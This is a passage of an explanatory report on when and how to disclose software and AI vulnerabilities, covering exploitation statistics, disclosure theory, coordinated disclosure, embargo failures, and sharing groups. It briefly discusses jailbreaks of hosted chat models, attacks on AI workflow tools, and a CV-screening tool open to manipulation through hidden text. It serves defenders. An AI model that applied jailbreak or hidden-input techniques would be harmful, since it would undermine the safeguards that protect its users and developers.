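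VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down 495 exploited vulnerabilities by age, which is more useful than any of the averages. Attackers exploited 116 of them on or before the day of publication, another 75 within a month, and 156 more within a year. For the remaining 148, or 30%, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication, when users had had plenty of time to install a patch.

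Publication cannot have caused the attacks that came before it. In those cases, secrecy kept the information from defenders while at least one attacker had it. Publication may well have helped those who attacked in the first month after it, and those are the cases a supplier has to worry about.

All three companies counted only exploited vulnerabilities, which are a small minority. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) puts the ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities at 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number published rose by 45% in six months, but the number exploited within 31 days stayed at around 200, much as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, about the usual rate. Garrity concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify the level of alarm over AI.

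His figures stop in June. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports from the same study that monthly disclosures had doubled during the year and that half of the vulnerabilities AI had discovered let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. However, Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked that summer. Attackers do not announce their methods, so that share may be too low. The safest reading is that most vulnerabilities are never attacked, but that suppliers should now plan in hours or days for the few that attackers want.

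Attackers target AI components. Garrity counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. Intruders harvested credentials from Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, and these were probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to Madhavapeddy, the first attempt to exploit one Langflow vulnerability came 20 hours after disclosure, and the first attack on marimo, a programming notebook, came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit.

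### The cohttp fix

Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain cohttp, a library for writing web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that let an outsider request files that were not in the folder a server is supposed to share. The person who reported it had found it using Claude Fable.

Before he looked at the report in detail, he asked an AI agent to examine the affected code for problems of that general type. The agent found several related flaws on its own, and in under a minute it built an exploit that worked against a test server on his machine. He then opened the proposed fix to public review. Review normally takes a few days, and the release follows in a week or two. Within about ten minutes, by his account, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He released the fixed version on 22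 August.

He takes the requests as a sign that automated watchers follow public code repositories. They may, but the timing does not prove it. Bassill's *Path-based attacks against web servers* shows a scanner working through a fixed list of requests of the same type in about thirty seconds, without targeting a particular flaw, and such scanners visit ordinary websites all the time. To tell whether the requests came from repository watchers or routine scanning, one would need to know how many such requests the site received in the days before the fix.

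Madhavapeddy's own experiment is better evidence than his server logs. He gave the agent more than a rumour by pointing it at the right code and naming the type of problem, but a stranger could learn both from a proposed fix. If a stranger's agent needs a minute and the reviewers need a week, an open review leaves attackers almost the whole week to act before it ends.

Installing the release was not enough to protect every server. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026) explains that servers that use a page's address to decide who may see it also had to call a new function. The library does not call it by default because existing programs may depend on the old behaviour.

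### Two theories of when disclosure helps

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) proposes estimating separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire wanted to explain how computer scientists' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" could both be right.

Whoever holds security information should publish it if it helps defenders a great deal and attackers hardly at all, as open-source developers do with their code. If it helps attackers and no defender can use it, the holder should keep it secret, as an army does with its plans. If it helps neither much, secrecy is not worth the trouble. If it helps both a great deal, the holder should share it only with selected defenders. Most reports of unrepaired weaknesses in AI components fall into this last group, because the people who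 must fix or work around them need details that an attacker could use.

Swire also explained why secrecy tends to stop working sooner in computing than on a battlefield. A pit hidden under leaves works well against the first attacker, but badly if attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another, and if the defender cannot dig a new pit in between. People who attack a chat model can try thousands of prompts, read every answer and post the successful ones, so a developer cannot rely for long on nobody discovering a jailbreak. With the screening tool, by contrast, an applicant usually sends one CV, never sees the score and hears only yes or no. If the firm compares the extracted text of each CV with the visible page, keeping that check secret could protect the firm for years.

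Swire's account does not cover how long a supplier should have before a vulnerability is made public. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a game between a supplier that decides when to release a patch and a public body that decides when to publish the vulnerability. The supplier pays the full cost of releasing a patch sooner but bears only part of the losses its customers suffer while they wait, so it tends to take longer than is best for everyone overall.

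In a simplified model, finishing a patch in t days costs the supplier k/t, and customers lose c for each day without it. The total, k/t + ct, is smallest when t = √(k/c). But a supplier that bears only a quarter of its customers' losses minimises k/t + ct/4 and takes twice as long. If k = 900c, the total is smallest at 30 days, but the supplier takes 60.

Now suppose the public body announces that it will publish on day 30, and that publication would multiply the daily losses by at least four. Each day past the deadline would then cost the supplier at least c and save it at most c in development costs, so it finishes the patch on day 30 and no customer suffers from the publication. Arora and colleagues found that the public body should generally allow less time than the supplier would choose for itself, and that when it does, the patch and the publication sometimes coincide.

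They also found that the public body should publish sooner if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature. Publishing sooner can raise total losses, because it exposes the users who cannot protect themselves. The argument also assumes that effort will produce a patch. If a weakness in a model's weights has no known fix, a deadline leads to more attacks without producing a fix sooner.

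### How often somebody else finds the same weakness

A supplier that keeps a weakness secret is betting that no attacker will find it. Two 2017 studies give different estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that private owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such vulnerabilities within a year, and that an exploit survives for almost seven years on average. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They estimated that 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year.

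Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only when somebody made it public, so they missed any that another attacker kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search for flaws at once, often for a reward, and would probably have found fewer rediscoveries in an obscure library. Both studies also cover only searches done with the tools available at the time.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the rediscovery rate has risen, though nobody has put a reliable number on it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that the company's researchers are seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The company shortened its disclosure deadlines partly for this reason. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026), Stanley told other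 open-source maintainers that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with AI as trivially easy for others to discover, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

The best-documented example is a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. According to Silcock, the security companies Calif and Wiz each found both in 2026, using models from different developers. A 2024 audit had already found one of them, but the PHP Foundation had not patched it because its developers could not agree on a fix and nobody could see how to exploit it. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Dan Lorenc, whose company ships secured versions of open-source software, describes a third discovery. On a Friday in October, one of the original researchers told Lorenc's team only that something was coming in PHP. That night the team found the same problem by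 asking a model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP".

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patch. The dates alone cannot show whether those attackers had found the flaws themselves or heard about them from somebody under embargo.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes another case. Outsiders who had independently found the same class of vulnerability published it within hours after an embargo began. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within a day.

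These stories involve software that many people were already searching for vulnerabilities, and nobody writes up the cases where no one else found the same one. The yearly rediscovery rate for a typical AI component could be anywhere from Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% to several times Herr and colleagues' 20%, but the decision to share does not always depend on knowing the exact rate.

### A rule for deciding

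The following rule is illustrative. It shows how the quantities fit together, and the numbers are not estimates for any real component.

Let H be the harm if an attacker learns of the weakness while nobody is protected, and let r be the chance that an attacker finds it without help in the period that matters. If the supplier tells no one, the expected harm is rH.

Now suppose the supplier tells n recipients, each of whom leaks the information to an attacker with probability l. The attacker stays ignorant only if it does not find the weakness and nobody leaks it, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − l)ⁿ. Let d be the protected share, meaning the fraction of the harm that the recipients prevent by acting in time. The expected harm is then

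[1 − (1 − r)(1 − l)ⁿ](1 − d)H.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the information without sharing (r = 0.10), and each of 10 recipients (n = 10) has a 1% chance of leaking it (l = 0.01), sharing raises the attacker's chance to about 19%. If the recipients prevent 80% of the harm (d = 0.8), the expected harm falls from 0.10H to about 0.04H, where H is the harm the attacker would do if they prevented none of it. If they prevent only 10% (d = 0.1), the expected harm rises to about 0.17H. Sharing reduces the expected harm only if the recipients prevent more than about 46% of it.

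The table gives the break-even share for other values, with l still at 1%. The last column is for full publication, where attackers are certain to learn of the weakness and the break-even share is 1 − r.

| Chance that an attacker finds it anyway | One recipient | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 14% | 61% | 87% | 94% |
| 10% | 8% | 46% | 78% | 90% |
| 20% | 4% | 28% | 61% | 80% |
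| 50% | 1% | 9% | 28% | 50% |

Sharing a weakness becomes easier to justify as attackers become more likely to find it themselves, because a leak is then less likely to tell them something they wouldn't have found anyway. If AI has raised that chance from 10% to 50%, a supplier that warns ten recipients needs them to prevent only 9% of the harm, instead of 46%, for sharing to be worthwhile. AI's skill at finding flaws is therefore a reason to privately warn people who can act on the information, although it is often cited as a reason to say less.

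The size of the group also matters. Suppose three of the ten recipients provide 75 points of the 80% protection, and the other seven together provide only five. If the supplier tells just those three, the expected harm is about 0.032H, compared with 0.037H if it tells all ten. An eleventh recipient added to the original ten would have to prevent at least another 0.8% of the harm to offset the added chance of a leak.

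A supplier should therefore ask what each recipient could do with the information, and leave out those who are only curious. For a jailbreak, the company that hosts the model may be able to protect all its customers with one filter, so telling that company may achieve more than telling fifty of its customers. The screening firm should be told if it can change a setting or check past rankings. A company that has never switched on the faulty feature doesn't need to act and can wait for the public notice. An outside researcher with no users to protect may still be worth telling if the supplier does not know how to fix the weakness and the researcher might.

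Recipients need the time and staff to act on reports, as well as the willingness. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That share should rise as maintainers work through the newer reports, but their workload is heavy. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who had received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

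### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only protection that arrives before the attack. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. If attacks begin after three days, as Rapid7's average suggests, and recipients take 87 days to patch, then d may be close to zero even if all of them eventually install the patch. A setting that recipients can change the same day may therefore be more useful than a complete repair that takes months.

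The rule also assumes that a leak does no more damage than a single attacker's own discovery, but a leaked exploit can reach many attackers at once. If that triples the harm, the recipients in the main example have to prevent about 73% of it, up from 46%, for sharing to be worthwhile.

Another assumption is that each recipient is equally likely to leak, independently of the others. In practice, a large company may pass a warning to hundreds of staff, and one intruder in a shared mailing system can read everyone's copy. Groups that exchange such warnings sometimes leak. The value of l should cover the whole embargo.

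Publishing a patch for an open-source library comes close to publishing the flaw, whatever the recipients have promised, and the cohttp case suggests that even a draft patch can reveal the flaw. A supplier planning such a patch should estimate the harm as if everyone will know about the flaw from the day the code becomes public.

Finally, when a developer can repair a hosted model alone, it can protect its customers without disclosing the weakness. The assumption behind the rule, that nobody is protected if the developer stays silent, is therefore wrong in this case. If the developer can remove most of the danger in a day, it should do so first and then consider what its customers still need to know, such as which of their past results were affected.

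These quantities are all hard to estimate, and a supplier that wants to avoid embarrassment can always pick a low r and a high l. The rule is still useful because a supplier applying it has to say who would act, how soon, and how much harm that would prevent.

### Secrecy and full publication

While a supplier keeps a weakness secret, its customers cannot protect themselves, and an attacker may find it anyway. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding it in any one month, the chance over six months is about 47%. The danger may also grow. The PHP flaw from the 2024 audit looked like a theoretical problem for two years, and then AI models turned it into a way to take over servers. Some suppliers still think it safest to tell nobody. Their best argument is that they can share a secret later but cannot take it back, which is true only as long as the secret lasts.

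It is right to withhold information about a weakness when no recipient could act on it, as with a weakness in downloadable weights that has no known mitigation. But this is rarer than suppliers may think. An employer that cannot repair a model can still stop using it to reject applicants automatically, but it will only know to do so if somebody tells it the model is unreliable.

People who want everything published argue that attackers often know already, that publicity makes slow suppliers act, and that the supplier of a free library has no list of users to warn privately. VulnCheck's figures support the first point for nearly a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities, Arora and colleagues' model supports the second, and the third is true of open source. Even so, immediate publication is worthwhile only if users can prevent most of the harm before attacks begin. In the illustrative case they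 would have to prevent 90% of it, and users who take 87 days to patch cannot come close to that. In October, mass attacks on PHP servers began shortly after the patch came out.

Once an open-source patch is public, an attacker's agent can read the code to work out what it fixes, so keeping quiet about the weakness mostly hurts users, who need to know that the update is urgent. Publishing is safest when the supplier has already fixed the weakness for everyone, such as when a developer has blocked a jailbreak on its own hosted model. The developer should still check before publishing whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models and, if it does, give those companies time to block it.

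## How coordinated disclosure works in software security

*Coordinated disclosure* is the software industry's usual compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it first to the people who can fix it, and the details become public later, on an agreed or announced date. In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC describes a process in which participants repeatedly ask what they should do with the information and who else needs it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

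### Why the compromise was a deadline

CERT/CC has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. In its early years it passed them to suppliers privately and usually published nothing until a fix was ready, which gave suppliers little reason to hurry. Researchers who got tired of waiting began to post their findings, sometimes with working exploits, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. Suppliers complained that this helped attackers before customers could protect themselves, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". The researchers answered that many suppliers fixed nothing until publicity embarrassed them.

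A deadline gave the supplier time to write a patch before the details came out, and it gave the researcher a publication date that the supplier could not postpone by doing nothing. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000 and still aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact a supplier. It will negotiate the date, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already using the vulnerability.

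People used to call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* explains that "coordinated" is now the preferred word because the reporter and the project each have their own needs and must work together.

CERT/CC requires every embargo to have an exact end date and time, so that a supplier cannot extend the deadline whenever it likes. It rules out repeated extensions that put off publication indefinitely, and recommends embargoes of a few days to a few months.

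The best-known deadline is the 90 days allowed by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products. Soon after it was set up in 2014, the team angered Apple and Microsoft by publishing flaws that they had not fixed in time. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that Google then allowed suppliers up to 14 more days, but only if they named the day on which they would release the patch. Since 2021, the team has also given users 30 days to install a patch before publishing the details, if the supplier meets the 90-day deadline. Several organisations changed their deadlines again in 2026, as AI sped up the search for flaws.

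Most researchers seem to accept the compromise. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, cites an internet survey of about 400 researchers in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). Roughly 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4% published everything at once.

### From first contact to public advisory

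Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made PDF file lets an applicant run programs on the screening firm's server. The researcher first has to find somebody to tell. In their July 2026 guidance, CISA and its British, Dutch, Japanese and American partner agencies recommend that every supplier publish a disclosure policy and a file called security.txt, which gives the right contact in a standard format. In the policy, the supplier should explain which kinds of testing it allows and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. That promise binds only the supplier. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, points out that the guidance doesn't change anti-hacking laws, so a prosecutor could still bring a case.

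The researcher then sends a report that describes the flaw, assesses what an attacker could do with it, and includes the smallest example that demonstrates it. CISA and its partners expect researchers to go no further into a system than they need to confirm the flaw. For instance, they should not copy or change data. The firm should not demand a confidentiality agreement that would stop the researcher from ever publishing.

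The firm should acknowledge the report within two or three working days. FIRST lists a firm's silence as one reason researchers go public early. If the firm has not replied after about two weeks, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to step in.

Next the firm *validates* the report by reproducing the problem and deciding how urgent it is. CISA and its partners warn suppliers not to assume that customers have switched on optional protections. In this example, the firm finds the fault in an open-source library it uses to read PDF files. It must then report the flaw to the library's maintainers, and somebody has to work out which other products contain the library. FIRST advises suppliers to keep a list of the components they use, and to set up contacts with the suppliers above and below them in the supply chain before anything goes wrong.

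The maintainers write the patch, since the faulty code is theirs, and the researcher checks that it works. The maintainers should also look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the library. If they cannot finish a patch within the time their policy allows, they should at least publish a mitigation.

The parties also need to agree on a publication date. They can set it once they know how long the patch will take, but FIRST advises discussing timing from the start, because misunderstandings about it are another cause of early publication. The date must allow the screening firm and the library's other users enough time to build the patch into their own products.

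On that date the maintainers publish an advisory. CISA and its partners want it to cover the affected versions, the cause, the severity, the patch, any mitigations and whether attackers have already used the flaw. Anyone should be able to read it without logging in, and software should be able to process it automatically. The advisory also carries a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. The identifier lets the screening firm's scanner match the flaw to the library, even if the firm, the maintainers and the researcher describe the flaw differently.

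CISA and its partners want suppliers to request identifiers for flaws they find themselves. They also want suppliers to avoid *silent fixes*, patches whose release notes don't mention the vulnerability, because users are slow to install them. But the catalogue of identifiers is under strain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers that year, and that CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Cisco has started to group related flaws under one "umbrella" identifier, which *Policy Pulse* notes conflicts with the guidance.

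Two international standards describe the supplier's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealing with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers checking and fixing vulnerabilities. Like the 2026 guidance, they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and so must suppliers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act's separate duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities took effect in September 2026.

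### When many suppliers share a flaw

FIRST wrote its guidelines because the ISO standards mostly assume one researcher and one supplier, and the PDF example already involves more parties than that. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes two ways a flaw can affect many products.

In a *vertical* supply chain, the products share a faulty component. One supplier writes the patch, and everyone downstream has to build it in. An example is a flaw in vLLM that affects every product running on it. Each extra link in the chain makes the patch less likely to reach users promptly. CERT/CC gives the example of a flaw in a library inside Android. After the library's developer fixed it, Google had to add the patch to Android, the phone maker had to adapt it to its own version, and the mobile network had to test the result before customers could install the fix.

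In a *horizontal* supply chain, several suppliers have made the same mistake in their own code, so each has to write its own patch. CERT/CC considers such cases rare but very hard to coordinate. In one case, it found more than 23,000 Android apps that handled encrypted connections unsafely, and it had to deal with thousands of suppliers. Copied code is one cause of these shared mistakes, as with the unsafe messaging code that Oligo Security found in several programs for serving AI models. A jailbreak that works on several developers' models is also a horizontal case, because no developer can repair another's model.

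Suppliers often fail to warn others whose products have the same flaw. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers pass information to programs. Somebody found it in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked how widely it had spread. In 2016, after an exploit was found in real use, investigators looked at other products and assigned 14 vulnerability identifiers. Suppliers may not know who else has the flaw, and FIRST adds that some keep quiet to gain an advantage over competitors. If one supplier patches early without telling the others, attackers can use its patch to find the same flaw in the others' products.

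A *coordinator* is a neutral body that passes a report to everyone affected and aligns their patches and publication. It can find contacts that a researcher lacks, analyse the flaw independently, and mediate when a researcher and a supplier disagree. FIRST recommends that coordinators working on the same case choose one to lead. CERT/CC takes cases that affect several suppliers, threaten essential infrastructure, or involve a researcher who wants to stay anonymous. It may also step in when a supplier has fixed a critical flaw without clearly telling its users.

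Coordinators cannot treat everyone equally well. CERT/CC says it is almost certain either to miss a supplier or to make some suppliers with finished patches wait for others. Large cases are also hard to keep secret. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* calculates that if each party has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking, a secret shared with 1,000 parties has only a 37% chance of holding. CERT/CC notified 1,643 suppliers about the 2021 flaws in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Those flaws were already public, but at the same leak rate, an embargo involving that many suppliers would have had about an 80% chance of failing.

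One remedy is to tell people at different times. CERT/CC first notifies those who must write a patch, because nobody else can do much until it is finished. It later notifies those who only have to integrate or install the patch. It sometimes also gives early notice to cloud companies and other service providers that can protect many users before a patch exists. This raises the awkward question of why one provider should get an early warning when its competitor does not.

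### VINCE

If 20 parties communicate in pairs, they need 190 separate channels. Routing everything through the coordinator avoids this but makes the coordinator a bottleneck. CERT/CC addresses both problems with VINCE, an online platform sponsored by CISA where all the parties to a case share one discussion.

CERT/CC's *Case Handling* describes how a case runs. A researcher fills in a form, and CERT/CC's staff may ask questions before they accept the case. They then add the suppliers they think are affected. A supplier that has heard about the case can also ask to join. Everyone sees the same discussion and the list of participants. Each supplier marks itself as affected, unaffected or unknown, and can write a statement for publication, which it may show the other participants beforehand. CERT/CC usually circulates a draft of its public notice, and the case page shows the expected publication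 date.

The shared discussion in VINCE makes it hard for a supplier to claim that nobody told it or that it misunderstood the date. But anyone who joins late can read the entire discussion, and participants can't message each other privately, though they can write privately to CERT/CC. A company that only needs to know which feature to switch off would therefore see any exploit someone posted for the people writing the patch. VINCE suits groups whose members need roughly the same detail, which is often not the case for the parties to an AI disclosure.

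In July 2026, the US government opened another route, a voluntary clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source projects use it to share vulnerabilities that AI has helped to find. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and prioritising these vulnerabilities when it launched. The clearinghouse also aims to stop participants from scanning the same software twice.

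### Three famous cases

Three well-known disclosures show how this works under pressure. In each of them, information came out before the parties had planned.

| Case | Who knew in advance | Planned secrecy | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Major DNS software suppliers and a few experts | About three months until the patches, then four weeks for the details | Details came out 13 days after the patches | Most suppliers had patches ready, but many users had not installed them |
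| Heartbleed, 2014 | OpenSSL's developers and a few companies | Eight days | A second finder reported the flaw; OpenSSL published after six days | Most users learned of it at the same time as attackers |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 | Chip makers and the largest software and cloud companies | About seven months | Outsiders noticed the patches; publication came six days early | Large companies had prepared, but many smaller ones had not |

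The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into numerical addresses. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to plant false addresses in it, which could send people to an impostor's website. Because the flaw was in the design of DNS, many suppliers had to change their software. They met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at a conference in early August and asked other researchers not to speculate until then. On 21 July one of them published a good guess. A security company that knew the details then confirmed it by posting an article too soon, and working exploits appeared within days.

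The coordination largely succeeded, because the suppliers kept the flaw secret until they had a fix to offer users. But FIRST notes that one DNS program, djbdns, had included the main protection since 1999. People had discussed its importance on public mailing lists, yet other suppliers left it out for nine years, until somebody demonstrated an attack.

Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or secret keys. A Google researcher reported it on 1 April 2014, and OpenSSL's developers planned to disclose it on 9 April. On 7 April they learned that the Finnish company Codenomicon had also found it, decided the secret was no longer safe, and disclosed it that day. A few companies, including Cloudflare, had received early warning and were already protected. Others, such as Yahoo, had to patch their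 servers while people were testing the flaw on them. Intruders used it to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in processors that let one program read data belonging to another. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about them on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, long after the usual 90 days. But Linux's developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making large changes to the system unusually quickly. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel's chips had a serious flaw, and the companies published the next day. Smaller cloud companies, some operating-system developers and CERT/CC had not been told beforehand, and CERT/CC's first public advice was to replace the processor. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel released an update that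 made some computers restart unexpectedly, and later that month it told customers to stop installing it.

Three famous cases cannot show how often embargoes fail, since the ones that go smoothly attract less attention. But they do show that an embargo can fail even if nobody leaks. Codenomicon found Heartbleed independently, and Linux's developers had to make their changes in public. The parties to an embargo should therefore have a warning and interim advice ready well before the planned publication date. If details are published early, FIRST recommends that the supplier issue an interim advisory at once, even if it has no patch.

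### The gap between a fix and its adoption

After the PDF library's maintainers release their patch, the screening firm's server stays vulnerable until the firm installs it. In a post about Project Zero's policy, Willis (2025), who heads the team, calls this delay the *upstream patch gap*, the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its component have not yet added it to their products. Willis says the gap became a serious concern as the team turned to components such as chips and their drivers.

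A company can stay exposed for longer if it applies only the changes that a supplier labels as security fixes. FIRST describes a bug that OpenSSL's developers fixed in June 2015 but did not recognise as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that had moved to the new release were protected 11 months earlier than those that had copied only the labelled fixes.

Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 to shorten the gap. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it now publishes the names of the supplier and the product, the date of the report and the date on which the 90 days run out. A company that uses the product can then ask the supplier what is coming and set aside staff to deal with it. Suppliers had given limited early notice before. For example, OpenSSL announced on 28 April 2016 that it would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May, which gave users five days to prepare.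 OpenSSL chose the timing and already had the fixes, whereas Project Zero usually gives notice before a fix exists, whether or not the supplier wants it.

The team also tries to record when each fix first reaches a user's device. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, and this date was "Unknown" for 46 of them. Some devices may have those fixes, but outsiders cannot tell how long the fixes took to reach users. In the other 11 cases, users got the fix on the day the supplier finished it. Most of these cases involved products such as Windows, whose makers send updates straight to users.

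Some people think even this notice helps attackers. In a 2025 discussion titled *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure*, a commenter called woodruffw argued that a small or stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could matter for security. An attacker who knows a report exists can watch for the change that fixes it and try to write an exploit before users have updated.

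Willis answers that the notice is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team releases no technical details, exploit code or anything else that it believes would materially help someone find the flaw before the deadline. This only partly answers the objection, because the attacker in woodruffw's example gets the details from the project's own code and needs the notice only to know when to look. Lorenc's team found the flaw in PHP after only a hint that something was coming there. Project Zero's list also gives the date of each fix, which narrows the search further. In 2026, FreeType, an open-source library for displaying fonts, closed four reports within four days each, so the fixes may have been public before the notices were.

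On the other hand, a notice may greatly help a company that did not know its supplier was working on a fix, and it adds little for attackers who already use AI agents to read every change to popular projects. The notice is riskiest for a small open-source library and much safer for a product whose code is secret, but Project Zero applies the same rule to both. Willis acknowledges that some suppliers with no companies downstream will get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix, but he thinks the benefits of a simple, consistent policy outweigh this.

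The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), welcomed the extra pressure on suppliers but feared that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also argued that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. In November 2026, 33 of Project Zero's 44 open reports still within their deadlines concerned Apple. But five of the six reports whose deadlines had passed without a fix concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

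## How closed sharing groups work in cybersecurity, aviation and biology

Coordinated disclosure brings together a new set of parties for each vulnerability. Organisations that regularly need one another's warnings can form a *closed sharing group*, which vets its members once and holds them to the same rules. Banks, power companies, makers of operating systems and security firms have such groups. Aviation has developed related arrangements for pilots' mistakes, and biology has done so for dangerous research data.

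### Industry sharing centres

An *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks and vulnerabilities. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set them up, and the financial industry founded FS-ISAC the following year.

FS-ISAC admits banks, insurers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers, and its fees depend partly on a firm's industry and assets. If a member bank finds that criminals are breaking in through a payment program that other banks also use, it can report this to FS-ISAC, which can alert all members. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, alerts draw on what members submit, and FS-ISAC may add reports from governments and commercial sources. An older copy of the rules says that members receive the information without the name of whoever supplied it,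 which matters because a bank that admits to a break-in may lose customers.

Technology vendors and companies that manage other firms' security can join, but each kind of company signs an agreement that binds it to the same operating rules. Members may not share the more sensitive alerts with non-members. FS-ISAC's *End User License Agreement* allows the centre to immediately end the access of a member that breaks the terms, and the member may not get its fees back. This would do little to deter a company that stood to profit from a leak, but an ordinary bank has good reason to avoid losing the warnings.

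Members also worry about their regulators. A power company that reports a break-in may be admitting that it broke a security rule. The electricity industry's centre, E-ISAC, is part of NERC, the body that enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. E-ISAC's code of conduct therefore forbids its staff to tell NERC's enforcement staff about possible violations, and forbids the enforcement staff to ask. The centre also promises in its guide for members, E-ISAC (2026), to remove identifying details before distributing a report widely, unless the member agrees to leave them in.

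These rules may not reassure everyone. Utility Dive reports that a commission thought the structure might still hinder sharing and called this "an obstacle without an obvious solution". If E-ISAC left NERC, it would probably lose funding and relationships it depends on. FS-ISAC keeps companies and officials further apart by running a separate forum for central banks and regulators.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

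Most of these groups mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how widely recipients may share it. The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely must ask the source for permission. The table follows the current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it from the source |
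| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the labels are not legally binding. Groups that want to enforce them have to write them into their membership terms, as Health-ISAC does in its *Membership Terms and Conditions*. The labels also don't specify how recipients may use the information or when the restriction ends. Under CISA's guide, listeners should treat a spoken warning without a label as CLEAR, so a speaker who forgets the label can release a secret.

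AMBER can stop a warning from being passed along an AI supply chain. Suppose the model's developer sends the screening firm an AMBER warning that some rankings are unreliable. FIRST defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. Employers get recruitment software from the firm, so they may not count as clients it is allowed to warn. Under CISA's guide, the firm would also need permission to forward the warning to its cloud host or a security contractor. The developer can avoid both problems by adding a sentence naming the groups the firm may tell, and the guide gives example wording.

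A RED warning can be even less useful, because an engineer who receives one is not allowed to tell the colleague who could switch off the faulty feature.

### The linux-distros list

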